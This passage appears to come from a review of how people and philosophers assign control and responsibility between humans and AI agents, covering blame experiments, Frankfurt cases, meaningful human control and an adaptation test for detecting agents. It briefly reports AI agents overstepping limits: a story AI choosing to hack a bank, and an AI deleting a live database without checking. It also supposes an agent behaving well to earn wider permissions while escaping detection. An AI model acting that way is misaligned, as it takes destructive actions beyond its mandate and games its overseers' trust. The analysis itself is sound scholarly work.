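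Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, built such results into his culpable control model. People judging a harmful event look for signs of personal control, but they also react immediately to whether the conduct seems good or bad. A negative reaction encourages them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame, which Alicke calls blame validation. On this account, someone who dislikes what Brown asked for may see him as more of a cause.

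Carro and Lagnado use the model to interpret their own results. In the model, control over one's behaviour means acting freely and on purpose, while causal control is how far the act produced the outcome. The model also includes control over the outcome, which means having wanted and foreseen it. In the dictated hack, Brown wanted the money stolen, while the AI was closer to the theft but perhaps less free. The model's idea of control is broader than Lewis's, which requires the outcome to vary with what the person wants. But even a broad idea of control doesn't explain the result in the driver's case, because he didn't want the accident any more when he had cocaine in the car than when he had a present.

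An experiment with the 900-euro refund could help separate guilt from control as explanations. Neither "refund order 114 in full" nor "keep customers from leaving" is an instruction to do anything wrong. If people still rated the employee as more causal after the precise instruction, guilt would be a poor explanation, and control would be a better one.

Which counterfactual people have in mind may also matter. Alicke, Buckingham and colleagues (2008), in *Culpable Control and Counterfactual Reasoning in the Psychology of Blame*, note that knowing a harm was easy to avoid does not by itself predict blame. But *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* describes three experiments in which counterfactual thinking did affect judgments. Participants rated people with relevant knowledge as more of a cause of the harm than ignorant people who acted identically. A statistical analysis traced this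 difference to participants imagining ways the harm could have been prevented.

Those participants imagined someone acting differently, whereas Carro and Lagnado's question removes each party altogether. The same kind of removal gave identical verdicts for all three refunds. If Carro and Lagnado had asked what would have happened had Brown named another bank, participants would probably have said that the AI would have hacked that one. In the vague request, Brown named no bank, so there was no choice of bank to change. The similar scores of 23 and 21 therefore show that people departed from plain but-for reasoning, but they may still have been using a different counterfactual.

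### Other experiments on people and AI

People don't always assign more responsibility to the AI when it has some autonomy. In four experiments, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, described a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. The team made a harmful mistake, and the story didn't show which member was at fault. In the second experiment, 602 people divided responsibility on a scale where 100 meant the employee was entirely responsible. Ratings averaged about 65 when the employee worked with an AI and 51 to 54 when the employee worked with a human. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than the human colleague, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the gap. The researchers did not preregister the experiments.

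The two sets of results are compatible. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had chosen the hack, while Nyilasy and colleagues left the choice unclear. When people have to guess who decided, they seem to guess the human. That matters for real incidents, where records may not show who decided what.

People do not always prefer to blame humans over machines. Across three studies with 628 people, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, with no difference between humans and machines. The lack of a difference may be because the humans and machines acted independently, with neither carrying out the other's orders. Qiao and colleagues asked 298 people about a patient who harmed herself after talking to a human or AI therapist. Participants rated both kinds of therapist alike on cause and blame, however much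 empathy the therapist had shown.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, measured perceived control. They showed each of 300 adults one of three stories about a legal recommendation that turned out to be wrong. The AI either searched documents, drafted a recommendation that a human reviewer could revise, or did most of the analysis while the reviewer checked for obvious procedural errors. As the AI's role grew, ratings on a seven-point scale fell from 5.1 to 3.9 to 3.3 for the reviewer's perceived control and from 5.6 to 4.4 to 3.9 for perceived responsibility.

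As Liu and Li acknowledge, this is weaker evidence than it looks for the graded response that was missing between Brown's vague request and no request. Participants read stories that described how far the reviewer could inspect and override the AI's work, then answered control questions about much the same thing. They may have been recalling the story more than judging control.

### From stories to evidence

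All these studies rely on invented stories, and the wording of a story can affect the answers. In Carro and Lagnado's story with the vague request, the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 American students a story about a medical chatbot's dangerous advice. In one version the chatbot "made an error", and in the other the advice "was generated by" it. Students with little experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible in the first version. The averages for all students were almost identical, at 50 and 49, so the effect of wording may be modest. A lawyer's choice of verbs may still influence some jurors.

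A log does not record what an AI intended. Carro and Lagnado's stories, however, open with what "investigations confirmed" and then give the AI's motive, so participants never had to work out who had chosen the hack. People in the PocketOS dispute had to argue about that sort of question. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018) point out in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* that most theories of blame start from an offence that people already know has happened, whereas jurors in a long trial may have to sift contradictory evidence.

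The question format may also affect the ratings. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which concerns blame between authorities and subordinates, warns that asking people about both parties may prompt them to compare the two. Carro and Lagnado's participants always rated Brown and the AI together. The participants were also English speakers in two rich countries, and unlike a verdict, a rating in a paid online survey has no consequences.

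### What mock jurors do with the AI's share

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most closely resembled a courtroom, in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* They taught 199 Americans simplified legal tests for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each participant then read two stories about harm involving generative AI and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that provided it (the deployer).

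Their participants did more than apply the but-for test. Among the parties they considered causes of the harm, they usually assigned more fault to those with more of a duty and more ability to prevent it. When two such parties were compared, the one ranked higher on duty and ability received at least as much fault as the other 84 percent of the time, compared with the 58 percent expected if the shares were shuffled at random. Duty and ability to prevent harm are sensible grounds for dividing fault, but a party can have both without having made the decision.

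Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks on both stories, 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one story. In one story, much like the PocketOS incident, an AI deleted business data. One participant assigned the AI 65 percent of the fault because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". Another assigned it 35 percent, reasoning that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to.

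Nguyen and colleagues then told all participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the user or the victim ended up with a larger share. Some of this increase arose because the remaining shares still had to add up to 100. After allowing for that, 26 of 95 answers still moved extra fault to the user or the victim. One participant had given the victim 10 percent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. After the AI was excluded, the victim's share rose to 25 and the user's to 45, while the deployer's fell to 30.

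California's ban on the autonomy defence could have a similar side effect, because a company can still argue that someone else was at fault. Jurors who think the agent chose the 900-euro refund in version 3 cannot assign any of the loss to the agent, so some may assign it to the employee who typed "keep customers from leaving".

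## Control without alternatives: tests from the philosophy of action

Carro and Lagnado could only infer how much control people thought each party had. Philosophers of action have tried to define control directly. Their best-known examples suggest that control and counterfactual dependence can each occur without the other. A person can control an action that would have happened anyway, and a person's wish can bring about an outcome he doesn't control.

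### Jones and Black

"I had no choice" is a common excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) traces it to the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had the power to act differently. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argued that the principle is false.

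Frankfurt starts with an example about threats. Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, the threat excuses him. But suppose he acts on his original decision, although he would have given in to the threat if he hadn't already decided. Frankfurt thinks the threat then leaves his responsibility unchanged. A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example.

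In Frankfurt's revised example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his intentions. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain to make him decide as Black wants. But Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, since he would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt concludes that being unable to do otherwise excuses people only if it is the only reason they acted as they did.

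Black could also be a machine or a natural force. Greenspan recounts a later Frankfurt example in which a man takes a drug because he likes its effects, unaware that he is addicted and would have taken it anyway.

This case has the same structure as the standby refund, where a colleague would have paid at five if the agent had not paid at three. But the colleague would have paid the refund herself, whereas Black would have made Jones act. So even the narrower fact that Jones, rather than somebody else, did it does not depend on what Jones was inclined to do.

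### A driver who does not steer

Nine years later, in *The Problem of Action*, Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. As Carter retells it, the driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he may never adjust either. On a straight, empty road, the car would have rolled the same way without him. Frankfurt still counts its movement as under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready and able to correct it.

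Frankfurt calls a movement purposive if adjustments would compensate for anything that interfered with it. Actions are movements that the person guides. A pupil's dilation as the light fades is purposive, but it isn't an action because the person doesn't guide it.

The driver's control still depends on a counterfactual, since he would have steered if a dog had run into the road. Di Nucci argues that this makes Frankfurt's two examples incompatible. The driver guides the car because he could correct its course, but Jones can't correct his own course with Black standing by. If acting requires that kind of guidance, Jones doesn't act, and the example fails. A defender could answer that Jones keeps his own powers until Black intervenes, but then the verdict on Jones's control depends heavily on whether we imagine him with Black or without him.

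### The climber who lets go

The best-known case of dependence without control comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to get rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do so by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. *On deviant causal chains* quotes Davidson's remark that the climber may never have chosen to let go and may not have done it intentionally.

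Without his wish, the climber would have held on. Philosophers call this kind of route from a wish to its fulfilment a deviant causal chain. The climber almost passes Lewis's test for control, because the other man's fall depends on what the climber's hands do, and that depends on what the climber wants. He fails only because Lewis also required a fairly wide range of alternatives. If the climber had wanted to lower the man gently to a ledge, his nervousness would not have made him do so.

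Something similar could happen at the shop. Suppose the employee wants to refund order 114 but needs permission, so she starts typing "refund order 114 in full?" to her manager. The agent, which can read the window, mistakes the unfinished line for an instruction and issues the refund. The refund depends on her typing and matches what she wanted, but she never ordered it.

Frankfurt used examples like the climber's to argue that no list of earlier causes can define an action, because a mere twitch could have the same causes. On his account, we have to look at whether the person is guiding the movement while it happens, and nobody is guiding the climber's hands as they open.

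### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer took Frankfurt's example to show that someone can be responsible for an action without controlling it. By control he meant the power to do otherwise, which Jones lacks. In a 1998 book, also called *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguished regulative control, which is the power to do otherwise, from guidance control, which depends only on the mechanism, their term for the process that actually leads to the action. Fischer maintains in *Responsibility and Self Expression* that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

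Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, summarise the two conditions for it:

- **Responsiveness to reasons.** The mechanism must be able to recognise strong reasons for or against the action, and lead the person to act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances. Strong drugs, brain manipulation and phobias can prevent this. An agoraphobic may accept that she ought to go out and help someone in the street, and still be unable to leave the house.
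- **Ownership.** The mechanism must be the person's own, which means that she has taken responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects, and she must have good evidence for both beliefs. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she can't blame the coin. Someone who has undergone brainwashing may respond to reasons well enough, but through a mechanism that isn't hers.

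These conditions suggest a procedure for testing control:

1. Identify the mechanism that produced the action, leaving out any backup that did nothing.
2. Hold that mechanism fixed and change the reasons for and against the action.
3. See whether the action changes to match.
4. Ask whose mechanism it was.

If Jones had learned that the action would ruin a friend, his own deliberation would have led him to refuse. Black would then have stepped in, but his intervention is a different mechanism, so it doesn't count against Jones's control. It also doesn't matter that Jones couldn't have brought about the alternative outcome, because we imagine it only to find out what his actual mechanism is like. The Halpern-Pearl definition treats the standby refund similarly, by holding the colleague's payment at zero.

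Suppose rescuers shout to the climber that they are a minute away. That is an excellent reason to hold on, and his deliberation would respond to it. But nerves opened his hands, and nerves don't respond to reasons, so he did not have guidance control. The coasting driver passes the test because he would steer around the dog.

The first step is the hardest to defend. We could describe the climber's mechanism as "nerves" or as "a mind whose wishes sometimes upset it", and under the second, broader description he responds to reasons quite often. It is also unclear how many reasons a mechanism must respond to. Taylor (2010) raises a separate objection in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, disputing that Fischer and Ravizza's conditions are enough for responsibility.

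### Could Jones have done otherwise after all?

Many philosophers think Frankfurt's example fails. Black needs a sign of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. But then Jones had at least one alternative, since he could have given the other sign. Critics call this alternative a "flicker of freedom". *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* gives the usual answer, that such a sign only precedes a decision and is too slight to make anyone responsible.

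The dilemma defence, which Carl Ginet and others developed, also starts from the twitch. If the twitch guarantees the decision, earlier events determined what Jones decided. Incompatibilists, who think determinism rules out responsibility, will then deny that he is responsible, and Frankfurt can't just assume that he is. If the twitch doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided differently after it, so he had an alternative.

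Frankfurt partly anticipated this, writing that the early phases of a decision must be causally related to the later ones, but that nothing has to determine the early phases themselves. This may not be enough, because if Black can rely on the twitch completely, Jones seems to have no options left once it has happened. Loutensock, in *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, argues that Ginet is open to the same charge, because he holds Jones responsible only if Jones could have prevented the sign, which assumes that responsibility requires alternatives.

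The dilemma matters less for software. A tester who has saved the random numbers behind an agent's output could act as a perfect Black by running a copy first, seeing whether it pays the refund, and replacing the agent only if it doesn't. The agent's choice would be determined, but an incompatibilist need not object, because the test is only for whether the agent controlled the payment and doesn't require it to be morally responsible.

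Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that Black's supposed power to make Jones perform an action he cannot avoid performing is inconsistent with what it is to act. If she is right, Black could perhaps make Jones's body move, but he couldn't make Jones act. Jones would then have had an alternative, which was not to act at all. This may save the principle, but it doesn't make outcomes depend on people. In the standby case, the agent could have avoided making its payment, but the customer would still have received 900 euros.

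Other critics treat the ability to do otherwise as a disposition, like fragility. A glass packed in foam wouldn't break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile. On this view, Jones keeps his ability to decide differently as long as Black doesn't intervene. Kadri Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, points out that we can assume Jones starts with whatever dispositions we think this ability requires. It is then hard to explain how Black could remove them without doing anything.

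Both sides recommend the same experiment, which is to imagine Jones deciding without interference from Black. Dispositional theorists use it to find out what Jones is able to do, while Fischer and Ravizza use it to find out whether he had guidance control. They disagree about whether the result shows that he "could have done otherwise", but a tester can run the experiment with the backup inactive without settling that question.

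### A reason that only one party can see

In the 900-euro refund, two parties might respond to reasons. To find out which one did, we can introduce a strong reason against the refund and let only one of them see it. Suppose the customer's bank has already returned the money. The customer might mention this to the employee on the phone that morning, or it might appear only in the order's record, which the agent reads. The table shows what would probably happen:

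| Who learns that the bank has paid | Version 1: "refund order 114 in full" | Version 2: "resolve the complaint on order 114" | Version 3: "keep customers from leaving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the employee | No refund | No refund | Refund |
| Only the agent | Refund | No refund | No refund |

In version 1, the phone call stops the employee from sending the instruction, but an obedient agent that sees the record still pays. In version 2, either the call or the record would prevent the refund. In version 3, the call makes no difference, because the employee doesn't know that the agent will pick order 114 and so types the same message. An agent that reads the record, however, passes over that customer.

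Changing the reasons gives a different result for each version, whereas removing each party in turn gave the same result for all three. It also doesn't require a view about which other messages she might have typed. The results do depend on how careful the agent is. In version 1, a more cautious agent would notice the record and check with her before paying, which would make the case look like version 2. In version 3, a careless agent might pay without reading the record. If it did, neither party's judgment would have responded to the reason, so nobody would have had guidance control over the refund.

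Version 3 also raises a difficulty about ownership, because neither the agent nor the employee meets both conditions alone. The mechanism that responds to reasons is in the agent, but an agent can't take responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. The employee can, much as she would for a coin toss, if she understands what she is relying on.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deal with this by treating the people and the machine as one mechanism. They were writing about weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had defined it in enough detail for engineers to build it. A person in the loop is not enough, since that person might just press a button whenever a light comes on.

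They propose two necessary conditions, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's. One of these, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The definition borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed with the facts. They illustrate the idea with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Changing the background would reveal this flaw, which didn't show in its record of correct answers.

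Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may hold them to account for it. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. Filler (2026) similarly worries in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that commanders will use such systems as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgment.

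All three refunds could be under meaningful human control. For version 3 to qualify, the agent would have to withhold a refund when the shop had good reason not to pay, and someone at the shop would have to know what the agent does with such a broad instruction and accept responsibility for it. The PocketOS deletion fails the tracking condition because nobody involved had a reason to delete the live database. So the two conditions can distinguish a well-managed delegation from a bad one, but not delegation from tool use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to show that high autonomy and human control can go together, so they did not intend the conditions to make that second distinction.

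Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whose reasons the system should track. The reasons could be those of users, designers or legislators, and they need not be good ones. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, both conditions are met. At the shop, if the owner wants to save money and the employee wants to please customers, the same refund can track the employee's reasons but not the owner's. They accept that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that their definition doesn't settle the matter.

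### Partner or instrument?

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, starts by asking who supervises the machine. A self-driving car pursues goals and follows rules, but people set those goals, and someone can stop the car or update its software. Nyholm compares it to a small child who rakes leaves because a parent asked. The child does most of the work, but the parent started the job and supervises it, so the two are acting together. In another example, a child with a gun carries out most of a bank robbery that an adult planned and supervises, and the adult is responsible.

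On this view, people are responsible in all three versions of the refund, and the remaining question is which people. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. In version 1, the answer to most of these questions is the employee. In version 3, she still sets the goal, but the developers and the shop's managers have more influence over how it is achieved. Nyholm describes a similar split for cars, where the traveller chooses the destination and the manufacturer determines how the car gets there, but leaves open how to divide responsibility between them.

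Supervision can be a weak form of control over a single action. If the refund goes out in a second, nobody can stop it, and the supervisor can only change the agent afterwards. Nyholm counts later updates as part of supervision. That is reasonable when asking who controls the agent's conduct over a year, but it helps little in deciding who controlled this refund.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that current systems act under supervision but denies that people and machines are therefore acting together. Two people who go for a walk together share an intention that strangers who happen to walk side by side lack. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, each person must intend that they act together, their plans must fit, and both must know all this. A self-driving car doesn't need any such intention. The journey will go just as well if the car aims to reach an address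 and the passenger aims to use it to get home.

Köhler thinks people use these systems as instruments, much as they use sniffer dogs or horses. Trainers must train an animal properly and warn buyers about the risks, and users must take care. In the refund case, we would then ask whether the developer tested the agent well enough and whether the employee took an unreasonable risk. The employee would be using an instrument in both version 1 and version 3, though a broad instruction may call for more care.

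### What a commander controls

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) offers a definition that does separate the versions. The paper starts with a drone that is ordered to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, but bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Some philosophers argue that nobody is responsible, because the drone is not a moral agent and the commander did not control its choice of target.

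Himmelreich replies by defining what he calls robust tracking control. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give that meets two conditions:

- If she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls the bombing. A commander who only orders it to patrol does not control which target it bombs, because in similar situations the same order would lead it to bomb a different target or none. But this commander does control whether the drone goes out and may bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and thinks controlling it is enough to make the commander answerable for taking the risk. He compares the commander to the head of a mountain rescue team who sends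 rangers after an injured climber. If a ranger dies, the head of the team must answer for the decision, even if it was the right one.

The employee in version 1 is like the commander who names the compound, so she controls the refund. In version 2, she controls whether the complaint gets some response. In version 3, she controls only whether the agent looks for customers to please, and perhaps spends money on them. The but-for test doesn't distinguish these cases because it checks only something like the second condition. All three messages were necessary for the refund, but only "refund order 114 in full" would reliably produce it.

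The definition also answers the earlier objection that the employee in version 3 controlled the refund because she could have typed "refund order 114 in full". The refund went out without that instruction, so the instruction fails the second condition.

Backups are a problem here too. In the standby case, even the order in version 1 fails the second condition, because the colleague would have paid the refund without it. Himmelreich excludes such cases by assuming that no two commanders have overlapping authority. He also presents his conditions as sufficient for control but not necessary, so failing them shouldn't prove that someone lacks control, although he draws that conclusion about the patrol order. The simplest repair is to assume that the colleague stays idle, as Fischer and Ravizza would assume about Black. The employee then controls the refund in version 1 but still not in version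 3.

That result depends on which situations count as relevantly similar, which Himmelreich leaves open. If the agent's records and random numbers must stay as they were that afternoon, "keep customers from leaving" produces the refund on order 114 every time, and the employee in version 3 passes. She fails only if we let the random numbers or the records vary. To find out whether an instruction gives someone control, a tester has to keep the prompt the same and let chance vary. Farzaneh and colleagues did the reverse because they wanted to know what a different prompt would have done on one occasion.

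## The adaptation test: does a system respond to changed consequences?

Most tests of control start with the parties already named, such as a commander and a drone, or an employee and an agent. In a real pipeline, it may be unclear which parts make decisions. The shop's system might contain a language model, a script that sorts complaints and a payment tool, all of which contribute to the refund. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues propose finding the decision-makers by experiment. Under their adaptation test, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy (its general rule for choosing actions) when told that its actions have different consequences.

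The idea behind this test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that reasons move an agent's behaviour. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone watching only the water couldn't tell whether the pipe was blocked by a rock or by a device built to block it.

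### The mouse on the ice

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that goes right can find the cheese by reaching the right square when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead:

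0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left gives only 0.30. The table shows what happens when the ice or the cheese changes.

| Chance of reaching the chosen side (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Finds cheese by going right | Finds cheese by going left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
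| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

If the mouse switches to the left once it learns that the cheese has probably moved there, it has adapted to a changed consequence. The lower two rows are harder because on very slippery ice the mouse has to aim away from the cheese to reach it. A mouse that always headed for the side where the cheese is more likely to be would adapt to changes in the cheese's location but not to changes in the ice, so a tester who changed only the ice would not see it adapt.

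### Changes the system knows about

The model of the mouse has three ordinary variables: the direction it chooses (D), where it ends up (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). Kenton and colleagues turn this into a mechanised causal model by adding a mechanism variable for each one, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism is p for X, q for U and the mouse's decision rule for D. If moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule, an arrow runs from the mechanism for U to the mechanism for D. This arrow points the opposite way from the ordinary ones, which run from the choice to the cheese, because the mouse chooses its direction in order to get the cheese.

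An experimenter can intervene on an ordinary variable or on a mechanism variable. Picking the mouse up and putting it on the left sets an ordinary variable once, after the mouse has settled on its rule. Moving the cheese for many rounds changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change and adjust. Only a change that the mouse knows about can show whether it adapts, because even a very clever mouse will go right and miss the cheese if someone secretly moves it once.

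Similarly, if a developer at the shop silently disconnects the payment tool, the agent will keep calling it, which shows nothing about what the agent was trying to do. Setting A to 0 in the refund model was also a silent change. To run the adaptation test, the developer would instead have to tell the agent, perhaps in the tool's description, that refund calls no longer pay anyone.

### How the algorithms find an agent

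The mouse responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because its position affects whether it eats. Kenton and colleagues separate the two with a pair of checks on each arrow between mechanisms. Take an arrow from the mechanism for W to the mechanism for V:

- Cut off W's effects on everything that follows from it. If V's rule still responds to changes in W's mechanism, W matters for its own sake.
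- Cut off V's effects instead. If V's rule then stops responding, it had been responding for the sake of those effects.

An arrow that passes both checks is a terminal edge. The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule passes because nothing further follows from getting the cheese in this model, and a mouse whose choices had no effect on its position would have no reason to change them when the cheese moved. The arrow from the ice fails because the mouse would ignore the ice if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it ate.

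The first algorithm draws the diagram:

1. Choose two variables, hold all the others fixed, and vary one of the two. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it.
2. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions, with the mechanisms included.
3. Check which arrows between mechanisms are terminal edges.

The second algorithm reads the agents off the diagram:

1. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism.
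2. Label a variable as a utility, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake, if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism.
3. Label everything else as chance.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them.

For the mouse, the algorithms classify D as a decision, U as a utility and X as a chance variable. They find no agents in a chain of causes where nothing adapts.

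The method can also reveal goals that nobody intended. Some researchers worry that a system recommending articles will push readers towards extreme views, because extreme readers are easier to predict. An earlier paper proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the reader's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from records of past readers. If readers reacted differently to recommendations, the records would differ, which would change the model's predictions and therefore the system's policy. The system therefore adapts to how it changes people's opinions, even though its designers meant to remove that incentive.

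### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- **Separate goals.** Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
- **Best play.** Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent responds with the best policy available, given what the others do.
- **No idle switching.** An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one.
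- **Only decisions adapt.** No terminal edge points to the mechanism of anything else.
- **Full access.** The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any fixed way.

Optimal play is a demanding assumption for a language model, which may misread or overlook a changed tool description. The algorithms can still detect a decision without the full set of assumptions if two conditions hold. First, the diagram must include something the agent wants, or a step towards it, that matters enough to shape its policy. Second, the experimenter must be able to change the consequences so that a different policy becomes best, in a way the agent can respond to. However, the algorithms may then mislabel other things as decisions.

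*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in *Discovering Agents* as theoretical rather than practical. MacDermott and Tom Everitt helped write both papers. One obstacle is the number of experiments, since the first algorithm has to vary each variable under many settings of all the others. The experiments are easier to do with software than with mice, because a tester can run the same agent thousands of times.

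### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room gets cold, so the thermostat fails the adaptation test. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass.

Many programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) also fail the test by themselves but pass when their training is counted as part of the system. Developers freeze the policy once training ends, so it stays the same even if its actions start to have different consequences. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they defend it as an insight because simple agents get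 much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

The majority in *Quoine* reasoned similarly when it looked past a trading program to what its programmer had known. If the shop replaced its agent with a script that refunds every complaint under 1,000 euros, the script alone would not be an agent. The script and its developer together would be an agent, because she would have written a different rule if refunds had driven customers away. This fits the common-sense view that the developer, not the script, decided on refunds, although she made that decision months earlier and had never heard of order 114.

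In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether a machine's internal states can stand for beliefs about a hidden world, regardless of how the machine was created. The beliefs must change with each new input according to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The machine's outputs must also be the best actions given those beliefs and some goal. The beliefs may be false, as long as the machine updates them consistently.

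A frozen policy can pass this test. The test concerns only the machine that was running that afternoon, so it suits the refund case better than a test that also involves the developer. However, the definition requires exact updating and optimal actions, and a tester has to know how the machine works inside. Biehl and Virgo also define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation of it, so the machine alone doesn't determine which beliefs and goals to attribute to it.

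### When the person and the machine want the same thing

In an assistance game, a person and a robot each act twice. Only the person knows her preferences, but the robot can try to infer them by watching what she does. Both receive the same score, which depends on her preferences and all their actions.

The first algorithm produces what Kenton and colleagues believe is the right diagram. The second then assigns all four decisions to one agent, because it groups decisions by the utility they serve and all four serve the same one. The shared utility breaks the assumption of separate goals, so the proof does not cover this case.

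A person working with an AI agent resembles this example more than any other in *Discovering Agents*. Developers train agents to pursue their users' goals. If the training succeeds, the employee who types "keep customers from leaving" and the agent that pays the refund share a goal, and the algorithm merges them. If the agent has learned to aim for closed complaints while she wants loyal customers, the algorithm can find two agents. The number of agents on the diagram therefore depends on how well the employee's and the AI agent's goals match, which has little to do with who chose order 114.

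Nyholm might welcome treating the employee and the software as one agent, since he thinks people and machines act together when a person sets the goal and supervises. But this doesn't help a manager who wants to know which of them picked the customer.

Kenton and colleagues hope to repair the algorithm by using what each party knows. A single decision-maker with a good memory can plan its last move first and work backwards. With two parties, the best way for the person to signal her preferences and the best way for the robot to read those signals depend on each other. This mutual dependence between decision rules could show that there are two parties, although the paper leaves the idea for later work.

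The algorithm can also miss an agent. Imagine a supplier whose choices affect only a buyer's profit. The buyer can't see each choice but knows the supplier's general policy and uses it to decide how much to order. The supplier therefore has good reason to adopt a policy that earns trust, but the algorithm classifies its choices as chance because no single choice affects the supplier's own profit. An AI agent that behaved well to earn wider permissions would be in a similar position.

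### A language model with fixed weights

If the shop tells its language model agent that refunds now drive customers away, a capable agent will probably start offering vouchers, even though its weights (the numbers learned in training) normally stay the same during use. This conflicts with the reasoning about frozen policies, which implies that the model should fail the adaptation test.

Whether the policy has changed depends on what we count as the policy. The complete function from prompts to outputs hasn't changed, because the agent has only received a different prompt, but news about consequences has changed the rule that leads from a complaint to a remedy. The rule is the better choice for a pipeline, since it is what the shop wants to know about. Kenton and colleagues also remark that it is easy to tell humans about changed consequences in ordinary language, and people can now do the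 same with a language model.

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt the definition from *Discovering Agents* but turn it into a scale. Using their own judgment rather than experiments, they rate a thermostat's adaptation as "none" and a language model's as "contextual", because the model adjusts to a conversation without changing its parameters. They give humans the highest rating, "reflective", because humans can rethink how they learn.

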